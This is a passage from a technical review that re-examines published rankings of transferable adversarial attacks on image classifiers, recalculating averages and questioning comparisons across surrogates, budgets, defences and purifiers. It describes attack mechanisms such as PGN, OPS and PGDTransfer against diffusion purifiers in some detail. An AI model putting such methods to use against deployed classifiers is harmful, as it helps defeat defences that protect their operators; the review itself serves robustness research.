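Many methods depend on a part that some networks lack. SGM needs shortcut connections, so it can't run on VGG-19. ConBP replaces ReLU with a smooth function in the backward pass, which would be pointless in a network whose activations are already smooth. TA-Bench could run ConBP on only three surrogates, while PNA and SE each ran on four. The retrained surrogates were all versions of ResNet-50.

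This distorts any average that doesn't cover the same surrogates for every method. On the original victims, accuracy under SE with the combined optimizer averages 28.71% over SE's four surrogates. Under the optimizer alone, it averages 42.42% over all ten, so SE appears to gain 13.7 points. But on SE's four surrogates the optimizer's mean is 37.41%, so the gain is only 8.7 points. More than a third of the apparent gain comes from leaving out surrogates such as Inception-v3. Li and colleagues avoid this error by giving no overall average for such methods, but a reader who averages the available results could easily make it.

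The same limitation applies to newer attacks. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports that ATT, another transformer-specific attack, transfers well between transformers but can't run from a convolutional surrogate. The paper proposes a competing attack that runs from both kinds of surrogate, so its comparison favours attacks with that flexibility. Flexibility matters less to an attacker who already has a suitable transformer.

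### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers use transformer surrogates more often, though mostly to support their own new attacks. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* adds transformer surrogates and two victims built without convolutions or attention. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) tests input-augmentation attacks with four transformers as surrogates. When the surrogate is ViT-B, the paper's own method is the strongest against every other victim but not against ViT-B itself, so choosing the attack with the highest success on the surrogate would have missed the one that transfers best.

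Some rankings hold across victim types. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) tests attacks from a ViT-B/16 surrogate on 12 other networks, including transformers, ordinary convolutional networks and convolutional networks trained to resist attack. TGR, which evens out the gradients inside a transformer's blocks, beats SSA, which alters the image's frequencies, on all 12. The paper proposes a different attack, so there was little reason to favour either of these two.

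Other pairs of attacks still switch order when the victim model changes. In the 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues, patch-wise PI-FGSM has a higher success rate than MI-FGSM on VGG-16 (74.9% against 57.9%) but a lower one on the transformer PiT (16.9% against 22.5%).

The attacks perform almost equally on medical images. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) compares seven attacks on convolutional networks and transformers, and the six that use one surrogate all have average success rates between 80.5% and 81.4% on unseen victims. The victim matters more than the attack. Among the convolutional networks, Inception-v3 is fooled 81–82% of the time and ResNet-50 72–74%, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. However, the reported surrogate–victim pairs stay within one family, either convolutional or transformer, so they don't cover the transfers between families where the ranking of LinBP and SGM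 reversed.

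## Tests at smaller perturbation budgets and against defended models

Most of the results so far come from undefended victims, at a budget of 16/255 or 8/255. In practice, an attacker may need a smaller perturbation, and the victim's operator may have trained the model to resist attack. In the one recent test that cut the budget to 4/255, the strongest and weakest attacks kept their ranks, but the attacks in between changed order. Adversarial training of the victim changes rankings more. Against a victim trained this way, attacks from an ordinary surrogate perform almost equally well, and a plain attack from an adversarially trained surrogate does about as well as a more elaborate one.

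### Robustness curves

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, introduced ARES, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 16 models, 14 of them defended. They argue that testing at a single perturbation budget can mislead, and draw two curves for each attack and victim model. One plots the model's accuracy against the perturbation budget, and the other plots accuracy at a fixed budget against attack strength, which for a transfer attack is the number of iterations.

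To draw the first curve, they search for the smallest budget at which the attack fools the victim on each image. The accuracy at budget ε is the share of images whose smallest budget exceeds ε. An image that the victim misclassifies without perturbation has a smallest budget of zero, so the curve starts at the victim's ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a victim model misclassifies one of ten images before any attack. To fool it on the other nine, attack A requires budgets of 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 12, 18, 25 and 40 (out of 255), and attack B requires 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 20 and 30.

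| Budget | Accuracy under A | Accuracy under B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 4/255 | 70% | 90% |
| 8/255 | 50% | 30% |
| 16/255 | 30% | 20% |

A is the stronger attack at 4/255 and B at the two larger budgets, so a paper could honestly rank either one first.

The search checks the victim model's prediction at every trial budget, which a real transfer attacker can't do. It also assumes that an attack that works at one budget works at every larger one. This is usually reasonable, but there can be exceptions because a larger budget changes the whole path of an iterative attack.

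### Momentum and diverse inputs on two datasets

ARES includes four transfer attacks. FGSM takes a single step of size ε, while I-FGSM, MI-FGSM, and DI with momentum take ten steps. The table gives victim accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Three of the defended victims were trained against perturbations with a per-pixel limit, the kind used here.

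| Attack | Undefended ResNet-56 | Three victims trained against this kind of perturbation | Four other defended victims | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 79.5% | 85.2% | 84.0% |
| FGSM | 72.9% | 67.5% | 65.1% | 67.0% |
| I-FGSM | 70.3% | 66.4% | 62.3% | 64.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 71.5% | 66.4% | 62.4% | 65.0% |
| DI with momentum | 73.3% | 65.3% | 63.4% | 65.3% |

On average, neither momentum (MI-FGSM) nor diverse inputs (DI) improves on plain I-FGSM. Both make the attack weaker on the undefended ResNet-56, where DI does worse than a single FGSM step. DI beats I-FGSM only on the three victims trained against this kind of perturbation, and on one of those by 0.2 points. Yinpeng Dong had introduced MI-FGSM the year before, so he had little reason to want this result.

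On ImageNet, MI-FGSM and DI lowered the victim models' accuracy more than I-FGSM and FGSM did. Dong and colleagues show this only as curves, for 1,000 images and eight victims. Six of the eight are versions of Inception-v3, some with a filter in front, so the eight results aren't independent.

Dong and colleagues suggest that image size explains the difference. ImageNet images have many more pixels than CIFAR-10 images, so I-FGSM can overfit the surrogate more, and momentum and DI have more overfitting to prevent.

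But the surrogates differed too. The ImageNet attacks came from an ordinary ResNet-152, while the CIFAR-10 attacks came from two adversarially trained networks. Dong and colleagues chose those two because images computed on the other models rarely fooled them. As with RFA in TA-Bench, momentum or resizing may add little when the surrogate is adversarially trained. Running the same four attacks from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network would separate the two explanations.

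Later results on ImageNet favour the second one. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) extended ARES to 55 ImageNet models under the name ARES-Bench. It tested five transfer attacks, MI-FGSM and versions of it with DI, TI, SI and VT, for 20 steps at 8/255. The benchmark plots robustness curves for attacks with full access to the victim model, but it reports transfer only at this budget, in grids of surrogate and victim models.

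DI was generally the most effective attack against models without adversarial training. This fits its first place in the equal-copy test, and it needed only one gradient per step, while SI used five. Adversarially trained models were generally most vulnerable to MI-FGSM, which uses no augmentation. The surrogates in that comparison were also adversarially trained, so augmentation again failed to help attacks from such surrogates, this time on large images.

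Liu and colleagues offer a different reason, arguing that an attack's strength on its own surrogate also matters against an adversarially trained model, and that transferability isn't the deciding factor. Ordinary surrogates are so easy to fool that this strength rarely distinguishes one attack from another. On an adversarially trained surrogate, an augmentation that makes the attack less direct can reduce its strength more than it improves its transferability.

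### Subtracting the victim's ordinary errors

Zhao and colleagues tested their 23 attacks against 11 defences, including filters applied to the image, networks that try to remove the perturbation, adversarially trained classifiers and Google's image-recognition service. Their success rate also counts images that the victim would have misclassified without the attack. The ordinary convolutional victims classify all the chosen images correctly when there is no attack, but a defended victim can misclassify many of them.

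One of the adversarially trained victim models classifies 77.8% of the clean images correctly, so it gets 22.2% wrong without any attack. The attack success rates against it are close to that figure, at 22.1% for PGD and 22.9% for DI.

Let S be the reported success rate, E the ordinary error and r the share of initially correct images that the attack fools. If every image the victim got wrong at first stays wrong, then

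S = E + (1 − E) · r, so r = (S − E) / (1 − E).

| Attack | Reported success | Minus ordinary error | Share of initially correct images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.1% | −0.1 points | about 0% |
| DI | 22.9% | 0.7 points | 0.9% |
| RFA | 62.0% | 39.8 points | 51.2% |

PGD's negative value means the perturbation pushed a few misclassified images back into their correct class. If that happens, r is somewhat higher than the formula gives, so the values in the last column are lower bounds.

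DI beats PGD by 22 points on the undefended victims but by only 0.8 points on the defended one, which could be run-to-run variation. An attacker can therefore learn almost nothing about the defended victim from DI's lead on the others. RFA, whose surrogate is also adversarially trained, fools the defended victim on about half of the images it would otherwise classify correctly.

ARES avoids the problem by counting success only among images that the victim classifies correctly before the attack. The 2026 review by Wang, Ge and colleagues uses the broader definition for its five defences. If a defence misclassifies any clean images, the attack success rates against it need the same subtraction before small differences between attacks can be interpreted.

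Zhao and colleagues conclude that the best attack against one defence may not be the best against another. Their main example is DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. DiffPure was vulnerable to attacks whose perturbations resemble image content. They suggest that a defence can overfit to the kind of perturbation its designers had in mind. An attack's rank would then depend partly on how much it resembles the attacks used to develop the defence.

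### From 16/255 to 4/255

The newest test of small budgets, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026), used the TransferAttack library to craft adversarial images on an ordinary ResNet-50 with PGD and six recent attacks. It then tested those images on an ordinary ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B. All the models in this comparison classified the 500 clean images correctly, so the results need no correction for clean-image errors.

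The table gives mean success rates on the three victims. The last column gives success on the surrogate itself.

| Attack | Part it changes | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 16/255, on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | Input | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 100.0% |
| BFA | Loss | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 27.0% |
| AWT | Surrogate | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 13.6% |
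| MEF | Gradient | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 61.8% |
| P2FA | Loss | 30.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 64.4% |
| FAP | Generator | 17.1% | 5.7% | 0.1% | 73.0% |
| PGD | Baseline | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 99.4% |

OPS is first and PGD last at both untargeted budgets. BFA, AWT and MEF reverse their order at 4/255, but they are within about two points of each other at either budget, too close to separate with 500 images. The gap between P2FA and FAP changes more clearly, from a 13-point lead for P2FA at 16/255 to a tie at 4/255. Similarly, CDA fell sharply at 8/255 in the earlier ranking.

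At 4/255, OPS's lead over PGD shrinks from 66 points to 11.5, but OPS still succeeds about five times as often. The attacks ran with the library's settings and may use different numbers of gradients per step, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from computation.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a budget of 16/255 exaggerates transfer, because a large perturbation can damage the image enough to confuse any classifier. Zhao and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that at the same ε, almost all transfer attacks change the image more noticeably than PGD does, on five measures of visible difference. Part of the gain over PGD may therefore come from damaging the image more within the same limit.

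The fall from 71.9% to 14.3% is weak evidence for the argument, though, because any attack gets weaker when its budget shrinks by three quarters. PGD also succeeded only 6.2% of the time with the full 16/255 budget, so a perturbation of that size doesn't by itself make these victim models misclassify images. Random noise, or a perturbation computed for a different image, would be a better control if it had the same size and a similar visible effect.

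In the targeted tests, AWT and BFA mostly failed on the surrogate itself, reaching their targets there only 13.6% and 27.0% of the time. Wang, Zheng and colleagues, however, attribute the low targeted success rates mainly to a failure to transfer, because many attacks still succeed on the surrogate. Their study lists ten steps for its targeted attacks, whereas the review by Wang, Ge and colleagues uses 300. OPS reached its target on the surrogate for every image, so its 11.7% is a better measure of targeted transfer.

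### Adversarially trained surrogates at 4/255

At 16/255, changing the surrogate helped PGD about as much as replacing PGD with the best of the six newer attacks. From an adversarially trained Swin-B, PGD had a mean success rate of 78.5% on four ordinary victims. This was higher than the mean for OPS from the ordinary ResNet-50, but one of the four victims was an ordinary Swin-B, which shares the surrogate's architecture and was fooled 95.6% of the time. On ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B alone, PGD averaged 69.7% and OPS 74.2%. PGD from the ordinary ResNet-50 averaged only 5.9% on those two victims.

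OPS also benefits from a better surrogate. It fooled ViT-B and Swin-B 94.7% of the time on average with an ordinary ConvNeXt-B as the surrogate, compared with 66.1% with ResNet-50. Liu and colleagues also found that ConvNeXt models were the best surrogates in ARES-Bench.

At 4/255, Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran all seven attacks between an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

| Attack | From ordinary to adversarially trained | From adversarially trained to ordinary | On the adversarially trained surrogate itself |
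|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.4% | 5.6% | 32.2% |
| FAP | 0.6% | 5.4% | 30.0% |
| MEF | 1.2% | 6.4% | 18.6% |
| AWT | 2.0% | 5.0% | 15.8% |
| OPS | 2.2% | 2.2% | 13.4% |
| BFA | 1.6% | 2.8% | 8.6% |
| P2FA | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.0% |

OPS is nominally first from the ordinary surrogate, but its 2.2% is only 11 of 500 images. From the adversarially trained surrogate, OPS drops to sixth and PGD rises to second. The four attacks that transfer best are also the four that most often fool the surrogate, as Liu and colleagues' explanation predicts, although seven attacks on one pair of networks can't establish that explanation.

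When the victims are also adversarially trained, PGD and OPS perform about equally, with average success rates of 5.8% and 5.9% over all pairs of four such networks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute PGD's success to the networks being sensitive to similar parts of the image. To check this, they marked each pixel value according to whether raising it would raise the loss, lower it or make almost no difference. These maps agreed between adversarially trained networks but had almost nothing in common between ordinary ones. If the networks share weak points, a plain attack on one will find some of the weak points of the others.

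A tie at under 6% could also mean that the budget was too small to show a difference between the attacks. Even when run directly on these networks, PGD fools them only 30% of the time on average, and OPS 11%.

To allow for this, Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide an attack's transfer success rate by its success rate when run directly on the victim. This ratio is useful for comparing victims but would be misleading for comparing attacks. When transferred from Swin-B to ViT-B, both adversarially trained, PGD succeeds on 13.6% of images and OPS on 13.8%. OPS has a higher ratio (79%, against 32% for PGD) only because it is much worse at attacking ViT-B directly.

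### Attacks on purifiers

A purifier tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested eight purifiers, including an averaging filter, JPEG compression and five diffusion-based methods, all in front of the same ResNet-50. The attacker has that ResNet-50 and lacks only the purifier, which makes the task much easier than an ordinary transfer attack.

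The paper's own attack, PGDTransfer, runs PGD through a fast diffusion purifier that stands in for the unknown one. Because the purifier is random, PGDTransfer averages the gradients from five runs at each step. DiffPGD, an earlier attack, also computes gradients through the stand-in purifier but uses one run per step.

The reported averages need correcting because they include the ResNet-50 with no purifier, and because the purifiers cause errors on an average of 7.3% of the clean images.

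| Attack at 4/255 | Reported average | Eight purifiers only | Minus ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the classifier alone | 25.7% | 16.5% | 9.2 points |
| DiffPGD | 66.0% | 65.6% | 58.4 points |
| PGDTransfer | 80.4% | 79.5% | 72.2 points |

The order stays the same, but plain PGD loses almost two thirds of its apparent success. Against DiffPure, its 6.0% falls to 1.2 points.

PGDTransfer beats DiffPGD on all eight purifiers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues gave both attacks the same stand-in purifier, budget and number of steps, so the 14-point gap probably comes mostly from PGDTransfer averaging five gradients per step while DiffPGD uses one. A matched comparison would give DiffPGD five runs per step as well.

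## Large rankings from open attack libraries

The largest published ranking also uses TransferAttack, the code library that supplied the attacks for the tests at 4/255. Wang and colleagues used it in February 2026 to run more than a hundred attacks under one protocol. The attacks share the code for loading images, taking steps and counting successes, so differences in that code can't affect the ranking, though differences in computation and tuning still can.

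### Three libraries

Wang and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and shrank them to 224 × 224 pixels. Each untargeted attack takes ten steps of 1.6/255 within a perturbation budget of 16/255. The surrogate is usually a ResNet-50, but methods designed for transformers use a ViT. Methods that change something other than the optimizer, such as the loss or the image, run on top of MI-FGSM. Each family of methods has its own table, and they advise against comparing families directly because an attacker can combine methods from several.

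An earlier library, *BlackboxBench*, covers fewer attacks but more surrogates. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) implemented 30 transfer attacks in it and ran them on CIFAR-10 and the same 1,000 competition images. The ImageNet tests use five surrogates and 17 victims, three of which were adversarially trained. The study reports 13,332 evaluations, each of one attack on one victim in one setting. The total is high partly because most attacks ran in four settings, untargeted and targeted, each with a per-pixel and a Euclidean limit.

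TAA-Bench, which is separate from the similarly named TA-Bench, is much smaller. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its ten attacks and ten networks but reports no success rates, so TAA-Bench provides code for a comparison but no ranking. All ten networks belong to the Inception and ResNet families. The benchmark also leaves out attacks with many settings because these are hard to reproduce.

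### How often a later method beats an earlier one

Wang and colleagues point out that several gradient methods published after variance tuning (VT) transfer less well than VT. Their table lists 21 later methods, ten of which score below VT's average of 52.7%. Three of the 11 that score higher (RAP, SMI-FGRM and Foolmix) lead by 1.2 points or less, which is too little to be a clear improvement with 1,000 images.

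The augmentations follow a similar pattern after DEM, a 2020 method that averages gradients over several copies of the image, each resized by a different factor. DEM's average score is 68.1%. Of the 15 augmentations listed after it, seven score lower, seven score higher and one, AITL, ties with it.

These counts depend on the choice of reference method. VT and DEM were each the best of their family when they appeared, so they are harder to beat than a typical predecessor. Each table is in roughly chronological order, so another way is to count the methods that beat every method above them. Four of the 21 gradient methods do so (EMI-FGSM, GRA, PGN and MEF), as do six of the 15 augmentations (SSM, SIA, STM, DeCoWA, L2T and OPS). Some of the others appeared at almost the same time as the method they lost to, so their inventors had little chance to test against it.

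Transfer attacks have therefore improved, but the gains come from a minority of papers. In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues describe a clear upward trend over seven years but also note that DI, from 2019, still beats some later methods. Both can be true because the best result can keep rising even when most new methods fall short of it.

The 2026 results show no such trend for surrogate modification. DRA (2022), which retrains the surrogate to match the gradients of the data distribution, averages 86.4%. Twelve later methods for convolutional surrogates all score lower, and the best of them, AWT, averages 74.4%. The results for generative attacks are similar. LTP (2021), which trains its generator to push the adversarial image's features away from the clean image's, averages 75.1%, and CDTP (2019), which TransferAttackEval calls CDA, averages 69.6%. All five later generators score below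 both, though one of them, DiffAttack, was designed mainly to make the perturbation hard to see.

### What the averages include

Wang and colleagues average each attack's success rate over 13 targets, of which five are defences and one is normally the surrogate itself. Attacking the surrogate doesn't test transfer, but it can change the average considerably. I-FGSM fools its ResNet-50 surrogate on 99.6% of images, which raises its average from 21.7% to 27.7%. Including the surrogate raises the average for OPS by only 0.7 points, because OPS is nearly as successful on the other targets. The published averages therefore understate the gap between weak and strong attacks.

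The next table recalculates the averages for the leading attacks and some older ones, all from a ResNet-50.

| Attack | Part it changes | All 13 columns | Without the surrogate | Seven undefended victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | Input | 91.2% | 90.4% | 96.5% |
| DRA | Surrogate | 86.4% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| MEF | Gradient | 77.5% | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| L2T | Input | 76.4% | 74.5% | 85.5% |
| DeCoWA | Input | 74.4% | 72.9% | 81.8% |
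| AWT | Surrogate | 74.4% | 72.4% | 80.9% |
| BSR | Input | 74.0% | 71.9% | 84.5% |
| BFA | Loss | 71.1% | 68.9% | 80.7% |
| PGN | Gradient | 70.6% | 68.2% | 75.7% |
| P2FA | Loss | 69.3% | 66.8% | 79.6% |
| DEM | Input | 68.1% | 65.5% | 76.4% |
| VT | Gradient | 52.7% | 48.8% | 54.6% |
| MI-FGSM | Gradient | 38.3% | 33.1% | 34.3% |
| I-FGSM | Baseline | 27.7% | 21.7% | 19.6% |

Excluding defended victims does not change the leaders of each family, but it changes some of the rankings below them. DeCoWA is slightly ahead of BSR over all 13 columns but almost three points behind it on undefended victims. SSM, the frequency-based attack also known as SSA, beats DEM by 0.6 points in the printed averages but trails it by 0.8 on undefended victims. AITL also falls below DEM on undefended victims, so only six of the 15 later augmentations beat DEM there. The count for VT stays at ten losses and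 11 wins.

TI's printed average (38.8%) is just above that of MI-FGSM, the optimizer it runs on. TI averages 31.1% on the undefended victims, about three points below MI-FGSM, but does better than MI-FGSM against the defences. Wang and colleagues say their version of TI blurs the gradient, which Li and colleagues had found to be weaker than shifting the image.

The loss table also contains arithmetic errors. BFA's printed average is 71.6%, but its 13 results average 71.1%, the value used above. FIA's printed average is 38.6%, but its results average 41.0%. Neither correction changes which attack ranks first.

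### Searching for flat regions of the loss

MEF and PGN, the two best gradient methods, search for adversarial images around which the surrogate's loss stays high. Suppose the loss is 10 at image A but falls to 2 nearby, while around image B it stays between 7 and 8. I-FGSM would choose A. If the victim's loss surface has a similar shape but is slightly shifted, A may land where the victim's loss is low, while B remains in a high region.

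PGN looks for such regions by penalizing the length of the gradient, since a short gradient means that the loss changes slowly. The attack then maximizes

L(x) − λ · ‖∇L(x)‖,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. An exact gradient of the penalty would require the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, which is far too large to compute for an image. PGN approximates the necessary part with finite differences, meaning that it compares gradients at two nearby points. If u is the direction of the gradient and r a small distance, the update direction becomes approximately

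(1 − δ) · ∇L(x) + δ · ∇L(x − r·u), with δ = λ/r.

The penalty thus reduces to a weighted average of the gradient at the image and the gradient a little way back.

MEF uses two opposing steps. The inner step searches for a nearby neighbourhood where the average loss is low, and the outer step changes the image to raise the loss there. MEF reuses the outer step's gradients in the inner step to save computation.

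It's uncertain whether flatness causes the success. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), which introduced PGN, and the MEF paper, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), both acknowledge a lack of theory connecting flatness with transfer. The ranking also gives some reason for doubt. RAP, which adds the most harmful nearby perturbation before computing each gradient, averages 53.6%. GNP penalizes the gradient's length with finite differences, as PGN does, but averages only 43.6%, 27 points below PGN. Something other than the shared penalty must explain most of that gap, perhaps the penalty's strength or the number of nearby points at which each attack computes gradients.

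### Local and learned transformations

Most of the older augmentations change the whole image at once. Several of the newer leaders change different parts in different ways.

SIA cuts the image into blocks and applies a randomly chosen transformation to each, such as rotation or scaling. BSR also cuts the image into blocks, but shuffles and rotates them. Networks differ in which regions of an image they rely on most, so a perturbation that still works after the blocks have moved should depend less on the regions the surrogate relies on. DeCoWA warps the image elastically, within limits that keep the object recognizable.

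The best transformation depends on the victim model. DeCoWA beats BSR on all three convolutional victims (98.7% against 96.8% on VGG-16) but loses to it on three of the four transformers (63.9% against 79.9% on PiT).

At each iteration, L2T chooses a combination of transformations from a set and learns which combinations work best for the attack. Its advantage over BSR comes mainly from ViT, the hardest of the undefended victim models for both attacks, where L2T reaches 63.2% and BSR 54.3%. The two attacks score almost the same on the other six.

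OPS combines random transformations with random perturbations of the current image and averages the resulting gradients. One term of the average has the form

∇L(f(T(x + r)), y),

where r is the random perturbation and T the transformation. The inventors of OPS treat T as part of the model, so that every transformation produces a new surrogate. The formula is the same if T is an ordinary change to the input, which is how Wang and colleagues classify it. OPS therefore doesn't need an entirely new mechanism to explain its results, but it uses more sources of variation at once than DI or VT.

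OPS has a large lead on every undefended transformer. It succeeds on 90.6% of images on ViT, 27 points more than L2T. Its lead over L2T averages 11 points across all seven undefended victim models and 23 points across the five defences. The average on the defences is higher mainly because of very large leads on two of them, including 47 points against DiffPure.

BlackboxBench predates OPS, and its best untargeted attack is SIA. In the 2026 table, SIA ranks sixth among the augmentations, but four of the five ahead of it (OPS, L2T, DeCoWA and BSR) don't appear in the results that Zheng and colleagues discuss. So the two rankings don't conflict on this point. PGN does well in both. In BlackboxBench, it is the best optimization method under the per-pixel limit, but VT is the best untargeted optimization method under the Euclidean limit.

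Zheng and colleagues also paired 15 attacks and tested the 98 pairs that could run. Combining attacks usually helped, and pairs that included SIA averaged 75.1%. SIA worked less well with LGV and MoreBayesian, which vary one network's weights, than with methods that attack several separately trained networks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that SIA's heavily transformed images are too unusual for the altered copies of one network to process well. Li and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation for why scaling weakened their combined optimizer.

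### Feature losses and surrogate weights

BFA and P2FA lead the table of new loss functions. Like FIA, BFA weights features by importance, but it computes the weights from images partway through an ordinary attack instead of from masked copies of the clean image. This is meant to suppress features that matter only to the surrogate and strengthen those that other networks share. BFA also handles features that support the true class separately from those that count against it.

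P2FA perturbs the features several times, guided by their importance, and then searches for pixels that produce the altered features. Most feature attacks instead update the pixels immediately after computing a loss on the features.

On the undefended victims, BFA averages 80.7% and P2FA 79.6%, compared with 39.4% for FIA. Part of this gap may come from a weak run of FIA, for example with a less suitable layer or too few steps. Wang and colleagues report 71.2% for FIA on VGG-16, but Zhao and colleagues, also attacking from a ResNet-50 at 16/255, had measured 97.1% on the closely related VGG-19. P2FA's 97.9% on VGG-16 is about the same as that earlier FIA result.

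During the attack, AWT uses the current adversarial images to adjust the surrogate's weights so that the loss becomes smoother and the images settle in flatter regions. MEF has a similar goal but changes only the image.

DRA beats AWT by 7 points on undefended victims and by much more on defended ones. In TA-Bench, by contrast, adding DRA's network to the combined optimizer made the attack 15 points weaker. A possible explanation is that the conditions here are closer to those for which Zhu and colleagues developed DRA. The BlackboxBench results support this explanation. Zheng and colleagues found that DRA, FIA, NAA and IAA generally need larger budgets to stay effective. DRA was the best surrogate method in their untargeted tests with a per-pixel limit, and MoreBayesian was the best in the other three settings.

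### Could computation explain the lead?

Wang and colleagues recommend that papers report how much computation an attack requires, but their tables don't list the number of gradients each attack computes. Readers can recover only part of this information from the methods' definitions.

Wang and colleagues cite AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM as later methods that fail to beat VT, and take this as a sign of unfair comparisons in earlier papers. But as they describe the two methods, both change only the momentum and the step size, which requires one gradient per step, while VT computes 21 in its original settings. Losing to VT therefore doesn't show that their ideas are useless, and MI-FGSM is a fairer baseline for both. Against MI-FGSM, AdaMSI-FGM gains 1.6 points and AI-FGTM loses 2.0, neither of which is impressive.

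Methods that average or compare gradients at two points do somewhat better. IE-FGSM, which averages the gradient at the image with the gradient at a point slightly ahead, reaches 43.1%, and GNP reaches 43.6%, about 5 points above MI-FGSM. VT is another 9 points higher. Methods that use more gradients evidently transfer better in this part of the table, although they differ in other ways too.

DEM gives the clearest indication of how much extra copies can help an augmentation. It resembles DI but averages several resized copies, and its success rate on undefended victims is much higher (76.4% against 50.9%). DEM also uses different resizing factors, so the extra copies may not account for the whole gain. Still, the seven later augmentations with lower averages than DEM would probably also do worse than a well-tuned DI with enough copies.

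The computation OPS requires can grow quickly. In a hypothetical attack that pairs each of ten random perturbations with each of ten transformations, OPS computes 100 gradients per step, or 1,000 in ten steps, while MI-FGSM computes ten in the same number of steps. The structure of OPS therefore makes it plausible that it has a large advantage in computation.

But extra computation seems unlikely to explain all of OPS's lead. In the tests by Wang and He, success rose only slowly once VT used more than 20 copies. OPS also beats DEM, which already averages several copies, by 20 points on undefended victims and by 42 on ViT. A fair test would give DEM, L2T and OPS the same number of gradients and plot their success as that number grows. OPS is the strongest complete attack in the library, but without such a test it is unclear whether its mechanism is the most efficient use of a fixed amount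 of computation.

MEF and PGN both need gradients at points other than the current image, so an uncertain share of their advantage over MI-FGSM comes from extra computation. MEF's lead over PGN is more convincing because MEF was designed to reduce this computation by reusing gradients.

DRA retrains the surrogate before the attack, which took 160 hours on one graphics processor for a ResNet-50. A ten-step MI-FGSM attack on the retrained surrogate then needs only ten gradients per image. An attacker with a few images would do better to run a more compute-intensive attack on an ordinary network, but for someone with millions of images, retraining could take less computation overall.

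### Default settings and saved files

Running every attack for ten steps with its usual settings makes the ranking easy to reproduce, but doesn't show each attack at its best. In an earlier study, Zhang and colleagues attacked from VGG-16 and raised VT by 4.3 points and EMI-FGSM by 2.1 through tuning alone. VT was ahead both before and after tuning. In the 2026 ranking, EMI-FGSM leads VT by only 2.0 points (54.7% against 52.7%), so tuning could reverse their order. Gains of that size wouldn't close the 25-point gap between MEF and VT.

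Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial images as PNG or JPG files before testing them. Many papers test images with fractional pixel values, which these files can't store. The first I-FGSM step in the earlier three-pixel example gave values of 121.6, 62.4 and 201.6, which an 8-bit PNG would store as 122, 62 and 202. Rounding changes a value by at most 0.5, which is about 3% of a budget of 16 but 12.5% of a budget of 4, so it matters more in the tests at small budgets. JPG compression can change the values further, because it discards some fine detail.

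The choice of model weights can have a larger effect. The developers of torchvision, a widely used collection of pretrained networks, have released newer ResNet weights trained with stronger augmentation. Wang and colleagues say the newer versions are more robust and recommend using them as the default. Two papers can therefore both report attacks from or against "a ResNet-50" while using networks that behave quite differently. Changing the surrogate's weights affects every result in its row, so researchers need to name the weights as well as the architecture.

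### Methods by the rankers themselves

Some people who built these libraries had also invented attacks in them. The names of all four TAA-Bench authors appear in the reference-list entries for two of its ten attacks, DANAA and GE-AdvGAN. The TAA-Bench paper reports no results, so this overlap affects only the selection of attacks. In the 2026 ranking, DANAA beats NAA, the method it extends, but GE-AdvGAN averages 52.2%, well below the older generators CDTP and LTP.

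The 2026 review's first two authors are Zhijin Ge and Xiaosen Wang, and its reference list includes a Z. Ge and an X. Wang on both the PGN and STM papers. PGN came second among gradient methods and STM fifth among augmentations. An X. Wang also appears on the VT, Admix, SIA and BSR papers, although a shared initial and a common surname alone are weak evidence that this is the same person.

People who rank attacks may unintentionally choose better settings for their own, which they usually know best. There is little sign that this decided the top places, since the leaders of all six untargeted tables (MEF, OPS, BFA, DRA, LTP and, for ensemble attacks, MoreBayesian) have other authors. Admix also finishes 11 points below the older DEM. The effect could still matter in the middle of the tables, where a few points separate many attacks. An outside group could check this by tuning every attack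 with equal effort on a separate set of images.

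## Re-evaluations of targeted attacks

Wang and colleagues also ranked targeted attacks, which they ran for 300 steps instead of ten. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) had made the case for such long runs in an earlier re-evaluation, *On Success and Simplicity*, published at NeurIPS 2021. They argued that targeted transfer had looked almost impossible mainly because researchers stopped their attacks too early. With 300 steps and a simpler loss, an attack that trained no extra models did about as well as one that trains a generator for every target class. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 tables, the same attack ranks near the bottom and often fails even on its own surrogate.

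### Why one chosen label is harder

A targeted attack must make the classifier predict a chosen wrong class, rather than whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023) points out that this requires both suppressing the true label and triggering the chosen one.

Targeted attacks are harder when the target class ranks lower in the network's predictions for the clean image. Zhao, Liu and Larson varied this rank. Their best attack succeeded 83.8% of the time when the target ranked second, which is almost an untargeted attack, but only 52.8% of the time when it ranked last of 1,000.

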